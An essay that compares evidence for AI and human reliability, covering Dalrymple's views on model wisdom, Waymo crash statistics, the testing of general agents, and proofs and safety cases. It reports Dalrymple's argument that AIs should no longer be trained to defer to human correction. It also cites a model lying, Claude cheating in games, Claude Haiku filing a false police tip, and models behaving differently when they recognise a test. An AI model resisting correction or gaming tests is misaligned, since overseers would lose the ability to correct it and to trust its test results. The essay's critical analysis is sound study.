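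This objection counts against giving both candidates the same test and comparing the marks. It doesn't show that people are easier to assess overall, because engineers can test an AI in ways that no employer can test a job applicant. They can put a copy of the AI in the same situation 10,000 times, change one detail and see what happens, or examine its internal workings while it answers. Anyone comparing the two needs evidence suited to each, and must then judge how much weight to give each kind.

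### Confidence in an AI's judgement

Dalrymple has moved a long way from proof towards confidence in AI models themselves. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that he had been "the most formal-verification" of the formal-verification people in AI safety. He now thinks some AIs are better than the average human at deciding whether they should do something. He uses this comparison to argue that developers should stop training AIs simply to defer to human correction.

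He started out as an optimist. At eight he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and for about 15 years he expected very intelligent machines to be very wise. He changed his mind because of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games and beat a version that had learned from people. This suggested to him that a machine could become dangerously capable without absorbing anything human, and he eventually turned to containment and formal methods.

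Meanwhile he kept questioning new language models to see whether they were becoming wise, by which he means able to judge correctly what is right. From GPT-2 until OpenAI's o3, which he calls a "pathological liar", he generally concluded that they were not. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to persuade him that they were. He considers Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps backwards and Claude Fable 5 a return to the right course. He now puts the chance that AI leads to catastrophe for humanity at less than 5 per cent, down from more than 70 per cent in 2022.

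Dalrymple bases part of his case on published experiments in which a model trained on examples of insecure computer code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so that training in one virtue tends to strengthen the others. If so, a badly flawed character should be visible in ordinary use, as he thinks o3's was. The experiments show that bad behaviour can spread from one area to another, but not that a model which behaves well in every area people have checked will also behave well in the rest.

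His other evidence comes from long conversations with the models. He calls it "radically empirical" and says, "I can't even transfer the evidence." He adds that listeners should not change their minds just because he is convinced. He suggests instead that they spend about $50 on access to several models and talk to each for a dozen or more turns about what it would like to become, with curiosity rather than hostility.

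A model trained on thousands of years of writing about wisdom can probably sound wise whether or not it would act wisely. The introduction that Claude Fable 5 generated for the interview describes this problem in the model's own case. Its agreement with Dalrymple would be equally likely whether it had grasped something true about goodness or merely reflected what thoughtful people approve of, and conversation alone cannot easily show which is the case.

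Dalrymple also relies on moral realism, the contested view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. He thinks sufficiently intelligent minds will tend to discover these truths, and he identifies this as his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. He puts the risk from being wrong about that tendency at roughly one percentage point of his 5 per cent. That is very low for a question on which philosophers have disagreed for centuries, though being wrong about it need not lead to catastrophe.

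Dalrymple does not expect any single AI to be perfectly reliable. His interviewer suggested that future models might do months of work on one instruction but have a small chance, perhaps one in 1,000, of betraying the user. Dalrymple replied that 20 AIs could work together and vote. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting on a given day and they are independent, the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸. If they are identical copies that always defect together, the chance is still one in 1,000, and the whole group would betray its user about once every three years. Voting also helps only if no member can do the damage alone, because some member of the independent group would defect about every 50 days.

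Asked about the problem of identical copies, Dalrymple said that giving them different standing instructions was probably enough, though using differently trained models would be better. One of his own examples suggests that different training is essential. He believes that Anthropic told Claude during training that it was in a test where breaking the rules was acceptable, and that Claude therefore cheats when it thinks it is playing a game. If he is right, every copy could have learned the same habit before receiving its instructions. His larger plan calls for a coalition of AIs with between 5 and 31 centres of power, so that one company's training mistake could not corrupt a majority.

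Dalrymple's plan still includes proof. He wants trustworthy AIs to prove things to each other and to produce formally verified software that protects everyone from hostile AIs. If humanity were better coordinated, he would favour a pause of about 12 years to improve alignment methods and bring the risk down to around 2 per cent. He does not consider that pause politically possible, so he compares today's AI only with the alternatives he thinks are.

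His confidence may be justified, but it doesn't meet the fourth step of the comparative argument, which needs evidence that other people can examine. If two people followed his advice, spent their $50 and formed opposite impressions of the same model, the conversations would give them no agreed way to decide who was right.

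## Evidence for a comparison, and what a proof adds to it

The comparative argument needs evidence that people who disagree can examine together. Dalrymple's conversations gave them nothing to count. If evidence can settle any comparison between an AI and a human, it should settle the one between driverless cars and human drivers, because the cars do a single task, millions of people already do the same task, and a failure usually leaves physical damage and a report.

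### Counting crashes

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. The robotaxis had 0.67 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which works out to roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, Waymo calculates a reduction of 95 per cent, with about 3 crashes instead of 58. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

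The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage data from the places where its cars operate, then exclude freeways and all but passenger vehicles. They raise the number of injury crashes because about 32 per cent of those in the United States are not reported to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common on dense streets.

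Any of these steps could bias the result. The correction for unreported crashes matters little. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Location matters more. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would give a reduction of 66 per cent, while the proper comparison, with San Francisco drivers, gives 90.

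*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method to examine crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. The researchers read 736 reports from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, instead of estimating what human drivers leave out. The answer was yes or maybe for 22 per cent of the reports.

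By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes overall than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore give very similar results for injuries, although both rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Teoh and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo does not yet operate.

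Robotaxis also have an advantage in injury comparisons because an empty car has no occupants to injure, and about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo finds 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

The average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars instead. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those drivers, and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general. This evidence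 is enough to settle the comparison with ordinary drivers for injuries on city streets.

### Rare deaths

Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. By the 3/n rule, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

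Driverless cars will presumably cause some deaths, and researchers would need to observe about 96 to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that before selling its cars, no company could show in this way that they were safe.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the shorter distance. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, so Waymo's death count could not show much either way. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

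A comparative standard has an advantage over an absolute one, because showing which of two drivers is safer can take far fewer miles than measuring either one's safety precisely, provided the difference is large. Suppose robotaxis have a fifth of the human death rate. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and robotaxis about 2. If robotaxis were really no better than people, two or fewer deaths would occur over that distance only about one time in 760. A billion miles would therefore be enough to show that robotaxis were safer, though not by how much.

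### Failures that a crash rate leaves out

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson calls the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

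According to Waymo, the cars hit nothing and injured nobody. Its injury-crash rate would therefore not count these incidents even if it covered freeways, which it does not. Dangerous behaviour can continue for a long time before it causes the harm that a crash rate records. If one in 500 entries into a closure injured a worker, 13 entries would have only about a 2.6 per cent chance of injuring anyone.

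Earlier in the year, thirteen reported incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May led to a recall, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Waymo took corrective action and began restoring freeway rides in late July. By November its cars were driving into closures again, so the correction had not fixed the whole problem.

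Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, and the DMV's stated reason included no comparison with them. A defender of the comparative standard could fairly ask how often people do this. Comparing them would require counts for both human and automated drivers, but police crash records omit drivers who enter a closure and leave without hitting anything.

Engineers can enforce and verify a rule like the DMV's remedy. A small program could check each route against a map and reject any that uses a freeway, whatever the driving software proposes. Proving that a car never enters a closed lane would be far harder, because that depends on the cameras recognising the cones.

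Regulators could also impose the remedy after the failure while leaving the cars on city streets. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) observed that allowing cars on the road early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that public anger at a crash could stop the industry. Either way, society survives and can learn from the failure. Those who argue for proof deny that society would survive such a lesson from superintelligence.

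### Why general agents are harder to compare

A general-purpose AI agent's work has no standard unit like the mile. The same agent may book flights and rewrite payroll programs. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in one booking in 1,000 and in one payroll change in 20. Its overall rate of serious mistakes is 0.15 per cent if 99 per cent of its work is bookings, and about 2.6 per cent if half of it is. Researchers could correct for the mix of tasks, as Waymo's researchers do for the mix of streets, but they would need human error rates for each task, and few employers record mistakes as thoroughly as police record crashes.

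The failures are also easy to miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A crash that sets off an airbag is noticed immediately, but someone counting Claude's failures in August could easily have left this one out.

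Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like the work customers give the model, so a clean result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in that work.

Models can sometimes recognise a test, and some have behaved differently when they did, which can make test results much less informative. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises, and that it recognises 95 per cent of tests. Out of 1,000 tests, only 50 could reveal the harmful behaviour, and the model has about a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. If it did, testers using the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.3 per cent, less than a third of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would help only slowly. A product need not be intelligent to cause this problem.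 Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced their emissions during tests, and measurements on the road exposed them. Evidence from real use is the best remedy for AI as well, when people can get it without too much danger.

Good conduct in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments that tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training situations were very different from those in the test. Two models could therefore get the same excellent score and deserve different amounts of trust.

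The second result is encouraging, and it fits Dalrymple's belief that virtues come together. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A comparison of two models should therefore include some situations that neither developer had in mind during training. Such situations run out over time, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

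New models arrive every few months, which leaves little time to build up a record for each one. To show that a model fails on fewer than one task in a million, auditors would need to check three million tasks without finding a failure. If each model lasts four months, that is 25,000 careful audits a day, and the count restarts with the next model. Waymo has a milder version of this problem. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the company's software changes constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo pools the miles anyway, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is easier to defend for successive versions of one driving system than for a chatbot and a newly trained successor.

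Agents can still be compared on common mistakes. A company could give its old model and a proposed replacement the same 10,000 past tasks and look only at the tasks that exactly one model failed. Suppose there are 25 such tasks, and the old model failed 20 of them. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the new one would happen about once in 490 trials. So these 25 tasks are enough to pick the better model for that work. But they provide almost no evidence about failures that occur once in a million tasks, which is where a proof is most useful.

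### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a manufacturer has proved that its robot fails at some job with a probability of at most one in a billion. Nobody should accept that figure as the risk, because the proof might not be sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for taking this into account:

```
P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)
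```

Here X is the failure and A is "the argument is sound". The proof supplies only P(X|A), the probability of failure if the argument is sound. People have to estimate the rest. If they put the chance of a flaw at 1 per cent, and think that the robot would fail 5 per cent of the time if there were one, then:

```
P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005
```

The risk is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500,000 times the proved figure. Proving a stronger bound of one in a trillion would not noticeably reduce it, because practically all of the risk comes from the second term. The proof's conclusion is not believable at face value, but the proof is still very valuable, because 1 in 2,000 is a hundred times lower than 5 per cent.

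How much that matters depends on what the robot is compared with. If a person fails at the same job once in 1,000 attempts, the robot fails half as often with the proof, and 50 times as often without it, at a failure rate of 5 per cent. If the person fails once in 10,000 attempts, the robot fails five times as often even with the proof. To match that person, the manufacturer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to 0.2 per cent.

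The 5 per cent is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It will be too high if the robot is well made and the flaw in the proof is minor, and too low if the manufacturer has relied on the proof and left out other safeguards. A flaw would also affect every robot built to the same design, so there is a small chance that a great many would fail together, which the average does not show.

Ord and colleagues were writing about the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One influential paper put the risk from a collider in New York state below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions,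 but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out and repaired the argument in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years.

A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is a reasonable guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. They divide mistakes into errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. A proof checker is very good at catching errors of calculation. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test made an error in their model when they left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's error was in the underlying theory, because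 he calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactivity.

This division shows what a formal proof adds to an informal one. Suppose a long argument written by hand has a 0.1 per cent chance of resting on a bad theory, a 1 per cent chance of using a bad model and a 5 per cent chance of a slip in the derivation. The chance of at least one flaw is about 6 per cent. With the same 5 per cent failure rate as before, the risk is about 1 in 330. If a proof checker reduces the chance of a slip to 1 in 10,000, the risk falls to about 1 in 1,800. More checking of the derivation would then hardly reduce the risk, so the engineers should work on the model, which for a robot includes the specification.

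When the calculated risk is moderate, a mistake in the argument could mean that the true risk is higher or lower. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any mistake means that the true risk is higher. No argument is beyond doubt, but a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first. The safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gives three arguments in turn: black holes should decay at once; if they don't, they should keep an electric charge that makes them detectable; and if they neither decay nor keep a charge, their effects on old, dense stars show that they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter.

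If the robot's manufacturer had a second, independent argument, also with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, both would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the risk would fall to about 1 in 200,000. Two proofs of the same specification would not be independent, because a requirement missing from the specification would undermine both.

### The probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood, who had shown with Strigini how little a clean test record can prove, later worked with the computer scientist John Rushby on what a proof can show. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), starts from the observation that a proof is evidence that a program never fails, rather than that it fails rarely. The natural measure of that evidence is therefore a probability of perfection, the probability that the program will never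 fail in use, however long it runs. Any chance that the proof is flawed or the specification is wrong lowers this probability.

This helps with backup systems, where engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two programs that may fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complicated program backed up by one simple enough to be perfect, like the household robot's neural network and its verified filter. Suppose the network proposes a command that the filter ought to block on one evening in 500, and that the filter has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. To be pessimistic, assume that an imperfect filter would miss every such command. Then:

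```
risk per evening ≤ 1/500 × 1/100 = 1 in 50,000
```

Multiplying the two numbers is valid here because a difficult evening can make the network more likely to fail but does not change whether the filter is perfect. A weaker dependence remains, since engineers who have misunderstood what frightens or hurts children may be too optimistic about both numbers.

Confidence that a system is perfect also changes what an observer can conclude from its test record. After 1,000 hours without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's observer had almost no reason to expect a billion more. An observer who already thinks, because of a proof, that the system is 99 per cent likely to be perfect can put the chance of a billion more hours without a failure at 99 per cent or higher.

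Tests in turn reduce the doubt that a proof leaves. The robot with a 1 per cent chance of a flawed proof would fail 5 per cent of trials if the proof were flawed. In that case, it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. If it passes them all, the chance that its proof is flawed drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 17,000, and the risk of failure on the next trial drops from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 330,000.

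The engineers don't need to know the 5 per cent, because a flawed robot that fails often would almost certainly have failed in testing, and one that fails very rarely adds little risk. After 1,000 clean trials, the worst case is a flawed robot that fails about once in 1,000 trials, which makes the risk on the next trial at most about 1 in 270,000. Without the proof, Littlewood and Strigini's observer would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 after the same record.

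These gains disappear if the trials don't resemble real use, or if a flawed system would behave well during them. The proof itself does not have this weakness, because a theorem about the filter covers every command it could receive, whether or not the network can tell a test bench from a kitchen. The theorem also still holds if the company replaces the network with a newer model, as long as every command still goes through the same filter. Testers would have to measure the figure of one evening in 500 again after such a change.

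### Putting proofs and tests together

Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough before a new configuration goes on the road, and then checks that judgement against its crash data. The comparison with human drivers is thus only one part of Waymo's reasoning.

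A safety case can also be comparative. Imagine that babysitters allow a serious injury on one evening in 3,000, and that the robot's manufacturer wants to show that the robot does no worse. With invented figures, the case might look like this:

| How the robot could injure the child | Evidence | Highest probability per evening |
|---|---|---|
| The network proposes a forbidden command and the filter misses it | Tests of the network, proof about the filter | 1 in 50,000 |
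| The sensors fail to see the child | Tests | 1 in 30,000 |
| The child moves faster than the model allows | Measurements of children | 1 in 100,000 |
| The robot does something harmful that no rule forbids | Trials in which robots and babysitters face the same emergencies | 1 in 5,000 |

The total risk is at most the sum, about 1 in 3,800, so the robot is slightly safer than the babysitter. Without the filter, the first line would be 1 in 500 and the total about 1 in 450, making the robot much less safe than the babysitter. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the proof, even though the theorem is not about babysitters and covers only one of the four dangers.

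The case could still be wrong, since it is an argument and Ord and colleagues' formula applies to it. The manufacturer may have left out a line, such as one for a battery fire. Waymo's freeway service had presumably passed the company's own process before the cars drove into the closures. Ord and colleagues point out that people who want a particular answer tend to find it. They recommend that a second team try to show that the danger is real, and that the two teams take turns criticising each other's work.

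The table also shows where more work would help. A filter that was certain to be perfect would improve the total only from 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 4,100. About three-quarters of the remaining risk is in the last line of the table, which covers cases where the robot has to recognise that a child is choking or decide whether to wake a neighbour. No one has a specification for those tasks, so the manufacturer can reduce that risk only with a better network and better evidence about how it behaves.
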